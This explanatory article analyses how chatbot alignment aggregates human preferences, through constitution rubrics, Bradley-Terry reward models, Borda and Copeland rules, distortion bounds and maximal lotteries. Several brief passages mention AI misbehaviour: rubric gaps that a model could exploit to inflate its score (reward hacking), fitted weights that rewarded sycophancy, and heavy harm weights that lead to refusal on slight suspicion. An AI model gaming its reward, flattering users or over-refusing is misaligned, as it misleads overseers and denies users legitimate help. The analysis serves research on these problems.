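One remedy is to give each criterion an explicit weight. Mu and others (2024) introduced Rule-Based Rewards, a method in which a language model judges replies against written criteria and the results become a reward for training. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole constitution and tests what happens when a developer changes the weights.

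The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's January 2026 constitution into a rubric of 329 items. Each item had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items because the best score on a single scale from soft to harsh would be somewhere in the middle. About 60 per cent of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful. The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust.

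A reply's reward is a weighted sum of its scores. Before training the model, the researchers had it rank replies based on the constitution, then fitted starting weights that predicted its rankings. They could then raise or lower individual weights.

In the padlock example, suppose each reply gets a score for helpfulness and a score for harm, and the reward is helpfulness minus *w* times harm.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm | Reward if *w* = 0.5 | Reward if *w* = 1 | Reward if *w* = 6 |
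|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | −26 |
| Locksmith | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instructions rank first if *w* is below 0.8, the locksmith response if it is between 0.8 and 5, and the refusal if it is above 5. The criteria and scores stay the same, so anyone who wants to know why the chatbot refuses can look at *w* alone. The public could also debate that number more easily than the habits of a model judge.

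Gaebler and colleagues tested this with three fairly small open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each setting of the weights, they trained each model on the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed pool. A higher weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful but more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request absent from this training. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean, with little effect on harmfulness. However, raising the weight on helpfulness also made some models more liberal.

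Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, such as praising a poem because the user says they like it, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive value. Training on them would have rewarded it. The researchers found the error by looking at the weight, which reading the constitution would not have revealed, and replaced it with a penalty. This substantially reduced how much users' stated opinions affected all three models' ratings of the same work.

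In another experiment, researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data for a job recommendation task. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbot. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it did not record which group benefited. This omission left the rubric-based reward model with little means of learning to favour the stereotype, although other items could still have carried some of the bias if they correlated with it.

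However, as in Chain of Alignment, a weighted sum allows other merits to outweigh a rule that says "never". In the padlock example, where helpfulness scores run from 1 to 10, a *w* above 9 would make a single point of harm outweigh any gain in helpfulness. But then the slightest suspicion of harm would be enough for a refusal, a fault similar to the one that led to the apology for "hey". A developer who wants a few absolute prohibitions would do better to remove the forbidden replies first and apply the weights to the rest.

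The rubric can also omit behaviours that matter. Nobody can directly adjust a behaviour that has no item, and a model might exploit the gap to raise its score. Gaebler and colleagues chose replies from a fixed pool, which limits a model's ability to find such gaps. They leave open what would happen under full reinforcement learning, where a model can keep producing new replies until one scores higher than it deserves.

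They also leave open who should choose the weights. In their experiments, the first set came from the model's own rankings, and the researchers then adjusted them. Asking the public for 89 numbers would not work, because few people could say whether clarity deserves 0.3 or 0.4. But organisers could train several versions of a chatbot with different weights on helpfulness, show people how each one answers the same difficult requests, and let them choose.

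### Methods borrowed from law

He and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that courts have long used to handle vague and conflicting rules. One is to tell every judge model how narrowly or broadly to read the rules. Under a narrow reading, which stays close to the words, the rule against assisting unlawful acts does not apply to the padlock request, because opening a shed is not in itself unlawful. Under a broad reading, which follows the rule's purpose, the same rule may require a refusal, since lock-picking instructions can help burglars. Without guidance, all five judge models in the study leaned towards broad readings overall, although this varied from rule to rule.

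The researchers wrote 12 such instructions, two for narrow and broad reading and ten based on more specific principles that courts use. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges give the same verdict and rises as their verdicts split more evenly. With five judges, two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97.

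The instructions were tested on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Judges with no instruction had the highest or nearly the highest entropy for each rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about the rule on making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on wanting only humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues also argue that allowing fewer methods of interpretation cannot increase disagreement. This is true if every judge uses the same single method and applies it in the same way, but not in general. If ten of the 12 methods lead to one verdict and two lead to the other, most interpreters agree. Allowing only four methods, including those two, would produce an even split. The effect depends on which methods remain, and the choice between a narrow and a broad reading can decide the case before any judge looks at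 it.

Another proposal is to rewrite the rule itself, as government agencies do when they turn a vague statute into detailed regulations. The aim is to find the set of rules *C* that minimises

(disagreement in the worst case) + λ × (penalty for undesirable text).

The penalty can discourage rules that are long, hard to read or far from the original wording, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the researchers had one judge model apply a rule under all 12 instructions while another step revised the wording to reduce the disagreement. They report that both this method and the interpretive instructions significantly improved consistency.

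Judges can agree with each other and still all be wrong about what the public wanted. The rules "Never explain how to open a lock" and "Always explain how to open a lock" would both produce almost perfect agreement. A penalty for changing many words would not distinguish between them, because they differ by only one word.

Courts can also refuse to apply a law. They can void a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and when two provisions truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. He et al. give "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" as examples of phrases in the public constitution that are too vague to guide a model. Removing the rules that contain these phrases would lose little guidance and leave less room for the judge model's own preferences. The principle about contradictions would be less useful, because "be helpful" and "do not assist unlawful acts" conflict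 only in some cases, and dropping both would be absurd.

Legal systems usually settle such partial conflicts with a hierarchy, as when federal law overrides state law in the United States, or with precedent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how a judge looks to earlier decisions, balances competing interests where those decisions do not settle the case, and gives reasons that later judges can use. A judge model in Constitutional AI also makes thousands of decisions, but they become training data for the reward model, and the judge model does not cite them in later decisions.

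A developer could instead keep a record of decisions about particular cases. Suppose someone has decided that the chatbot may give instructions for opening a locked shed to a user who says the shed is theirs. A judge model could look up that decision when the next user asks about a locked bicycle. It would still have to judge whether the bicycle is enough like the shed, but it would have a past decision to guide it as well as the word "helpful". Members of the public could decide the first cases themselves. Huang and colleagues propose something similar, in which participants judge a model's behaviour in particular situations.

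## Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons

Most developers who collect comparisons skip written rules and fit one reward model to everyone's choices. When people disagree, no single set of scores can match all their choices, so the fitting has to settle their disagreements somehow. This is true even though the model seems to remove the need for an executor, since the higher score wins.

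Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a sugar tax is a good idea. The chatbot could say yes directly and give reasons, cover both sides while leaning slightly towards yes, or refuse to discuss politics. A hundred people rank these three replies.

- 51 people rank direct first, hedged second and refusal last.
- 49 people rank hedged first, refusal second and direct last.

The 49 do not want a chatbot to take sides, so they would rather get no answer than a plain verdict. The 100 rankings give the developer 300 comparisons to fit.

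### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply *y* to reply *z*:

P(*y* beats *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the scores of the two replies, and σ turns the gap between them into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of −1 gives 27 per cent.

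Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

sum over all comparisons of ln(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))),

where the winner is the reply that the person chose. If the winner's score is higher by 2, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the winner's score is lower by 2, it adds 2.13. The loss therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the only comparisons were between two replies and split 51 to 49, the best gap would be ln(51/49), or 0.04, and the model would predict exactly 51 per cent.

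Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what this model usually assumes about annotators. Each reply has one true score, and each annotator judges it with some random personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases on two replies follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The 49 people all have the same consistent ranking, which differs from the majority's, but under these assumptions their disagreement counts as random error in judging a scale that everyone shares.

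One scale cannot reproduce both rankings. To match the splits between direct and hedged and between direct and refusal, the model would have to score hedged and refusal each 0.04 below direct. Their scores would then be equal, so the model would predict an even split between them, although all 100 people prefer hedged to refusal.

The best fit is a compromise, with scores of about 0.71 for hedged, 0 for direct and −0.80 for refusal. (Only the gaps matter, so one score can be set to 0.)

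| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged or direct | 49% | 67% |
| Direct or refusal | 51% | 69% |
| Hedged or refusal | 100% | 82% |

The hedged reply wins, and the model predicts that two thirds of people prefer it to the direct reply, but slightly less than half do.

### A voting rule nobody voted for

These scores rank the replies in the same order as a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. A reply's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. Hedged gets the average of 49 and 100 per cent, or 74.5 per cent. Direct gets 51, and refusal gets the average of 49 and 0, or 24.5.

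Halpern and colleagues explain this match with a theorem for an ideal case, in which the developer knows, for every pair of replies, the exact share of people who prefer one to the other, and can give every reply any score. If the loss has a minimum at finite scores, the scores that minimize it rank the replies exactly by Borda score.

The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives, for every reply *y*,

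average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of P(*y* beats *z*).

P on the right is now the actual share of people, so the right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*. (If *z* is *y*, both sides count it as one half.) The left-hand side is the average share the model predicts, and it rises with *r*(*y*). A reply with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score.

Fitting gets every reply's average right even when it gets every comparison wrong. In the table, the model predicts 67 and 82 per cent for the hedged reply, where the true figures are 49 and 100, but both pairs average 74.5.

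The equation in the proof goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the Borda result for RLHF, and Borda's rule is the most notable of the implicit voting rules that An and Du describe. Methods that skip the separate reward model do not avoid the Borda result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that the best-known of these methods, direct preference optimisation, uses the same model of comparisons and the same form of loss. It scores a reply by how much more probable training has made that reply.

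A public body that adopted Borda's rule for an election would probably have to defend it, because the rule has a well-known weakness. In the example, nobody ranks refusal first, but including it changes the winner. Direct beats hedged by 51 to 49 if the developer leaves refusal out, and hedged wins easily if the developer includes it. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in the 1950s. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* defines the condition as requiring that the group's choice between two options depend only on how individuals compare those two.

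In practice, a language model usually writes the replies that people compare, so how often refusals come up depends on the model. Suppose refusals make up a share *q* of the replies drawn for comparison. The hedged reply's Borda score minus the direct reply's is then 0.5*q* − 0.01, which is positive when *q* is above 2 per cent. With the same people holding the same opinions, a developer would end up favouring the direct reply if its model refuses this question once in a hundred times, but the hedged reply if the model refuses once in twenty times.

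### Three results from the same votes

Halpern and colleagues report that, before fitting the model, many prominent projects keep only the label that most annotators chose for each pair and discard the rest as noise. In the example, this leaves direct over hedged, direct over refusal, and hedged over refusal.

Direct now wins both of its contests, hedged wins one and refusal wins none. Fitting still ranks replies by Borda score, but every share in the data is now either 0 or 100 per cent, so a reply's Borda score is the fraction of its contests that it wins. By changing the labels, the developer has therefore changed the voting rule to Copeland, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

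The developer has also removed the evidence that the vote was close, so the fitting procedure treats 51 to 49 the same as 100 to 0. No finite scores fit these labels perfectly, because widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss a little more. The size of direct's lead over hedged therefore depends on when training stops or on how strongly the developer penalises large scores.

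A more cautious developer might distrust close results and keep only choices with more than 72 per cent support. Only the preference for the hedged answer over the refusal passes. The direct answer no longer appears in the data, so the comparisons do not determine whether it should rank first, second or last. A reward model will still give it a score, which has to come from the model's earlier training or from comparisons on other questions.

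| Data used for fitting | Result |
|---|---|
| All 300 comparisons | Hedged wins |
| The majority label for each pair | Direct wins |
| Only choices with over 72% support | The winner is left open |

Majority labels make sense when there is a right answer. If two of three annotators say that Paris is the capital of France and the third clicks the wrong button, ignoring the third loses nothing. The 49 people in the example made no such mistake, so ignoring them discards their preferences.

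However, small panels have a less drastic effect. Suppose a developer asks three random people about each pair and keeps their majority choice. If 51 per cent of the population prefers direct to hedged, about 51.5 per cent of such panels will too. Over many panels, the labels are still closely split, and hedged still wins. With independent panels for each pair, each panel would need roughly 460 people before direct came out ahead. A reward model fitted to a real dataset with three or five annotators per pair therefore behaves somewhere between the Borda and Copeland rules, usually nearer to Borda when opinion is closely divided.

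### Near-duplicate replies

Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Suppose the developer adds a second refusal, worded differently, and people have no preference between the two. The best fit changes even though people hold the same opinions as before. Hedged's score relative to direct rises from 0.71 to about 1.20, and the model now predicts that 77 per cent of people prefer hedged to direct. This happens because everyone prefers hedged to a refusal, so each new refusal adds another comparison that hedged wins unanimously.

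Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that rules this out. When a developer adds a near-duplicate, it should score almost the same as the original, and the other scores should hardly change. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this requirement.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a repair that gives each reply a weight. If all possible replies were laid out on a map with similar replies close together, the weight *w*(*y*) would be the share of the map closer to *y* than to any other candidate. The loss weights each comparison between *y* and *z* by *w*(*y*) × *w*(*z*), and includes a small penalty to discourage very large scores.

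If the direct, hedged and refusal responses each cover a third of the map, two nearly identical refusals share that third, with a sixth each. Each comparison with a refusal then counts half as much, but there are twice as many of them, so the scores return to 0.71, 0 and −0.80, apart from the effect of the penalty.

How well this works depends on the map. Two pieces of advice that differ only by the word "not" may be close together on it even though they are opposites. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they do have to decide what counts as close.

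The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences change gradually across the map, which isn't always true. Suppose we replace the refusal with a copy of the hedged reply that contains an embarrassing spelling mistake. All 100 people prefer the clean version to the copy, while 51 rank direct above both and 49 rank it below both. These rankings are the same as in the original example, so hedged again beats direct by 0.71. It wins because everyone prefers it to its misspelt copy. If the two hedged versions share half the map, the weights reduce the gap to about 0.5, but hedged still wins.

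### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far, each reply could have any score, regardless of the other replies' scores. Under that condition, Borda's rule never reverses a preference that everyone shares. But a reward model that has to score unseen replies calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't set each score separately. This can make it reverse even a unanimous preference.

Suppose a crude reward model can detect only how cautious a reply is, with 0 for direct, 1 for hedged and 2 for refusal. It multiplies this number by a weight, so hedged always scores between the other two. Suppose that this time 90 people rank hedged first, refusal second and direct last, while 10 rank direct first, hedged second and refusal last. All 100 prefer hedged to refusal. But most people prefer both cautious replies to the direct one, so the best-fitting weight is positive, at about 0.49. Refusal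 therefore gets the highest score, 0.99, although nobody ranked it first.

Better features would solve that case. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that the problem can occur even when the features can represent everyone's opinions. They study linear reward models, in which a score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and assume that each person's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features. The developer could therefore respect every unanimous choice by copying one person's weights. Yet fitting the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of other losses, can still reverse a unanimous choice.

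With invented labels for the features, their construction works as follows.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60 per cent of people value detail and warmth equally, so they rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40 per cent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they have the opposite ranking. Every comparison splits 60 to 40, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The model can produce these scores with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth.

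Now add a near-copy of C with slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, where the gain in warmth is twice the loss of detail. The first group prefers the copy because it is warmer, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail. The fitted model scores it below C, because it rewards detail and ignores warmth. (Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of A and B, so that the balance among the comparisons stays the same.)

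The model could correct this by giving warmth a large enough weight, but that would disturb the scores of A, B and C, which differ much more. C and its copy have almost the same score, so ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare fitting a reward model's weights to allocating a limited budget. When people disagree about two options, a large gap between the options' rewards adds a lot to the loss, because some people prefer the option with the lower reward. This keeps the weights small. Training then uses the limited weight to fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, and the model can fail to follow a unanimous preference about a small difference.

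Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule based only on which reply the majority prefers must also reverse some unanimous choices. They propose an alternative based on the Copeland rule. This method builds the ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers the replies that a linear model can place there without reversing a unanimous choice, and picks the one with the most majority wins. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that this procedure can fail to find a ranking if people's opinions do not fit the linear model. They also found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof about fitting, but the result still holds once it is corrected.

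A more flexible model does not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. But the counterexamples become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible. Their counterexample for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112 carefully placed replies.

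They also find that fitting a linear model respects unanimity when the comparisons cover every direction of difference between replies evenly and all the differences are the same size. A developer can rescale the differences, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would need to collect many more pairs in which one reply is warmer and the other is more detailed.

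### Why developers fit a model anyway

A chatbot's next reply will usually be one that nobody has judged, whereas an ordinary election collects votes on every candidate. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of chatbots, where people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its score directly. In reward modelling, each reply typically appears in a single comparison, so *N* replies come with only *N*/2 comparisons, too few for any voting rule to rank the replies reliably.

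A reward model avoids this problem by learning from features that many replies share. If people have compared hedged and direct replies on thousands of political questions, the model can score a hedged reply about a sugar tax even if nobody has seen that reply. Relying on shared features can also make the model score a reply that everyone rejected above the one they chose, but a developer cannot simply remove this reliance because the model needs it to score new replies. Fitting a separate model to each person would preserve disagreements between people, but most annotators supply very few comparisons.

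There is also a case for Borda's rule. In the original example, everyone ranks hedged first or second, while 49 people rank direct last. Under the Copeland rule, direct would win by a margin of two people, and those 49 would get their least favourite reply. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Many people would want that from a chatbot that talks to everyone, at least on political questions.

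Critics usually object that such a rule favours bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether the hedged reply is better here depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons do not record. If the 51 think the hedged reply is useless and the 49 only mildly dislike the direct one, the hedged reply is a poor compromise.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify the compromise. If hedged and direct start equally likely and τ, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.71 makes hedged about 1,200 times as likely as direct, so the answer that 51 per cent of people like best would almost never appear.

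### How far this applies to large networks

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each reply that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models meet neither condition. A large network fitted to sparse data combines votes from many similar prompts, so its ranking of replies about the sugar tax may not depend only on votes about the sugar tax. The network may apply something like Borda's rule to types of reply, but which replies count as the same type depends on what it has learned.

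Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network's predictions approach the true shares of people who prefer each reply. The proof assumes that every reply has a true score and that the Bradley-Terry model, applied to these scores, gives those shares. No such scores exist for the 51 to 49 example, so the result does not apply to it.

They also argue that developers do not need the Bradley-Terry model, because a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, and they suggest that an ordinary binary classifier could do this. But using a classifier does not necessarily change the voting rule. If the classifier takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, the ideal prediction is the average share of people who preferred that reply to the alternative, which is again the reply's Borda score.

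It is less clear how often large networks reverse unanimous choices. The proofs treat the features as fixed, but developers often train the whole network, which can change the features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Even if they are right, a proof that some set of replies would make a network reverse a unanimous choice does not show that such replies are common.

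Nasipuri and colleagues measured the problem using an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements written by a language model. They converted the statements into 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to 500 such groups at a time. This model reversed 2.24 per cent of the choices on which all five people agreed and 22.71 per cent of the other majority choices. Their method, which directly penalises such reversals, lowered these figures to 0.44 and 1.72 per cent.

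These results count reversals in the same comparisons the researchers used for fitting, so they do not show which method would do better on new statements. Five people can also agree by chance, and would do so on one pair in 16 if they all chose at random. Not every reversal of a majority is a mistake, since Borda's rule itself puts hedged above direct against a majority of 51. The 2.24 per cent is still notable, because Borda's rule with free scores would have reversed none of those choices.

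A larger network with better features might well reduce that figure, but it could not fix the mismatch in the sugar tax example, which does not depend on features. A model of any size that gives each reply one score and uses the Bradley-Terry formula has to misstate at least one of the three splits. Methods such as Nash learning avoid that restriction by training on the pairwise preferences directly.

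## Intensity of preference and majority cycles

A single score fitted to pairwise choices cannot show how strongly people feel about each reply. It also cannot represent majority cycles, in which each reply loses to another by majority vote.

### Two towns with the same votes

Suppose two towns each have a chatbot that tells people how to get to a bus stop, either with written directions or with a map. In the first town, 199 of every 1,000 people cannot see the map well enough to use it. The directions are worth 1 to them and the map 0. The other 801 already know most of the stops, so the map is worth only 0.1 to them and the directions 0.

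Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. Someone for whom replies *y* and *z* are worth *u*(*y*) and *u*(*z*) chooses *y* with probability

σ(β × (*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))).

The noise parameter β measures how reliably people choose the reply that is worth more to them. The table uses a β of 5.

| First town | Share of people | Value of directions | Value of map | Chance of choosing directions |
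|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot use the map | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Everyone else | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Average | | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50.0% |

The votes split evenly, although the directions are worth about two and a half times as much as the map to the average person. In the second town, 199 of every 1,000 people need the map because they cannot read the local language, while the others slightly prefer directions. The votes split evenly there too, but the map is worth two and a half times as much as the directions.

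If each person votes once and anonymously, the data from both towns look like tosses of a fair coin, and collecting more votes would only confirm the 50 per cent. The people who need the directions already choose them almost every time, so a greater need would add hardly any votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing a reply does not rise in a straight line with the difference in value between it and the alternative. Two populations can then have identical win rates but different average welfare (the average value people get from the replies).

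### How much welfare a rule can lose

The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare of the reply the rule selects. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best reply. A developer who chose directions in both towns would get an average welfare of 0.080 in the second, where the best reply gives 0.199, a ratio of 2.5. Tossing a coin would give a ratio of 1.4 in each town. But if there were 100 possible replies and only one was what the minority needed, a random pick would nearly always miss it, and the ratio would go back up to about 2.4.

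Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that, with many possible replies and one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The last factor is close to 1 unless β is small, so the limit is roughly β/2. Reward-model training does worse. Without a drift penalty, it always gives the reply with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above.

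| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 0.1 more | Best guarantee of any rule | Reward model, lower bound (asymptotic) | Reward model, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 20 | 100 |

The asymptotic column shows only the leading term, which becomes accurate as β grows without limit, so the 10 in the second row is not a proven value for β = 10.

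Distortion gets worse as people choose more reliably, because at a high β even a mild preference produces an almost certain vote. A majority with a weak preference then votes nearly as consistently as a minority with a very strong one.

The bounds assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, that one person's 0.5 counts as much as another's, and that everyone has the same β. They also assume unlimited comparisons and apply to each prompt separately, so they do not address the problem of scoring unseen replies.

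The worst cases also arise only when most people get almost nothing from any reply. Suppose the majority in the first town valued the map at 1 and the directions at 0.9. Everyone would vote as before, but the averages would be 0.92 for the directions and 0.80 for the map, a ratio of only 1.15. Most people presumably get some use out of either of two competent replies, so the loss in practice may be much smaller than the bounds.

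### When the drift penalty makes it worse

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model can increase the loss. Suppose β is 10 and the possible replies are A, B and C. Of every 1,000 people, 999 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If the starting model almost never writes C, the penalty prevents training from making C likely, which leaves only A and B as practical options. On average, people value A about 100 times as much as B.

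But suppose C appears 2,000 times as often as A or B in the comparison data. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B beats C about ten times in 10,000, mostly because of its one enthusiast, and A beats C about six times, so training favours B. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with β.

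*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies people compare and those the starting model tends to write. If the two match and the developer limits extreme scores, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the worst of the distortion by having people compare replies from the model about to be trained.

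### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three people rank the replies about the sugar tax.

- The first ranks direct first, hedged second and refusal last.
- The second ranks hedged first, refusal second and direct last.
- The third ranks refusal first, direct second and hedged last.

The third person would like the chatbot to stay out of politics, but wants a direct answer if it gives one. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the group prefers a direct answer to a hedged one, a hedged answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a direct answer, each by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who described it.

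Scores that matched all three majorities would have to put direct above hedged, hedged above refusal, and refusal above direct. This is impossible, so any set of scores must contradict at least one majority or contain a tie. Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three replies the same score here. Equal scores give reinforcement learning no signal to change how likely each reply is, so the chatbot's answer depends on its earlier training instead of on these three people's preferences.

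How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles but give no figures, and Halpern and colleagues explain how cycles can arise but don't estimate how common they are. To measure how often cycles occur, researchers need many people to compare at least three replies to the same prompt, as in OpenAI's public input project. Typical datasets are too sparse for this. Strong minority preferences are even harder to count because researchers cannot detect them from single anonymous comparisons, as the example of the two towns shows.

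### Answering with a mixture

A developer can let the chatbot choose among the replies at random instead of forcing a cycle into a ranking. A *maximal lottery* assigns each reply a probability so that no other way of picking replies would be preferred to it more than half the time. For the three people above, it gives each reply a probability of one third, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time.

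The probabilities are less obvious when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 100 people have these rankings:

- 40 rank direct first, hedged second and refusal last.
- 40 rank hedged first, refusal second and direct last.
- 15 rank refusal first, direct second and hedged last.
- 5 rank direct first, refusal second and hedged last.

The direct reply beats the hedged one by 60 to 40, the hedged reply beats the refusal by 80 to 20, and the refusal beats the direct reply by 55 to 45. In a cycle of three, the lottery chooses each reply with a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. It therefore chooses the direct reply about 67 per cent of the time, the refusal 22 per cent and the hedged reply 11 per cent. The hedged reply has the highest Borda score, but the lottery chooses it least often.

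Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to whole language models. It looks for a model whose replies people would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best guarantee in the table, even with a drift penalty.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let W(lottery) be the average welfare from the lottery and W(best) the highest achievable. Because σ flattens out, the share of people who prefer the lottery's reply to the best one satisfies

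share − 1/2 ≤ β × (W(lottery)/4 − *k* × W(best)), where *k* = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The lottery wins at least half the time against any reply, including the best one, so the left-hand side cannot be negative. W(best)/W(lottery) is therefore at most 1/(4*k*), the formula for the best guarantee. A Borda winner may lose to the best reply head to head, so the proof of its upper bound has to use this kind of inequality twice, which squares the bound.

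The guarantee concerns the worst case, and the lottery has no more information about intensity than a reward model does. It also does not necessarily protect minorities, because if one reply beats every other, the lottery always chooses it. In the original sugar tax example, it would always give the direct answer, as the Copeland rule does. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) investigates whether the same guarantee could hold for several overlapping groups at once as well as for the whole population.

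Working with pairs also takes more computation. A hundred replies need 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs. For a fixed list of replies, a standard optimisation method called linear programming finds the lottery. A language model can write endless replies, so developers instead use self-play, training the model against opponents based on its earlier versions. If preferences form a cycle, a change that helps against the latest opponent can hurt against an older one, and training may cycle too. Raheja and Pochhi describe a method whose final model converges to the solution.

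The main drawback for users is unpredictability. Someone who asks about the sugar tax twice could get an opinion the first time and a refusal the second. Chatbots already vary their wording, but here the policy varies too. An auditor would need to ask the same question many times to distinguish an intended refusal rate of 22 per cent from a fault. Halpern and colleagues also note that adding a near-copy of a reply can affect the lottery, however close it is to the original, although adding an exact copy does not.

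### What richer questions recover

Asking each person for more than one comparison gives a developer some information about intensity, but this helps only if the aggregation rule uses it. A reply that loses all its majority contests may be the one a minority badly needs. Gölz and colleagues prove that the β/2 limit still applies to any rule that rarely or never picks such a reply, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

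The developer could ask everyone to make the same comparison more than once. Asking twice would not be enough to tell the towns apart, because in both towns about 31 per cent would choose directions both times and 31 per cent would choose the map both times. Asking three times would be enough. In the first town, about 24 per cent would always choose directions and 19 per cent would always choose the map, while in the second town these figures would be reversed.

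In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average welfare between two options. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. The more obvious method of estimating each person's values and averaging them can need four times as many repeats.

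Their result assumes that the developer knows β and that a person's answers are independent, but someone who sees the same two replies again may remember their first answer and repeat it. Real datasets also contain few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Another option is to ask each person about two different pairs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's taste as an arrow in the space of a reply's features. Suppose that in one population, half the people want as much detail as possible and the other half want as little as possible. In a second population, tastes for detail and warmth point evenly in all directions. Any one comparison splits each population 50 to 50.

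Suppose each person compares two pairs of replies. In one pair, the first reply is more detailed and warmer than the second, and in the other it is more detailed but colder. Everyone in the first population chooses the more detailed reply both times or the less detailed one both times, but only half the people in the second population do. The researchers prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, including how divided people are.

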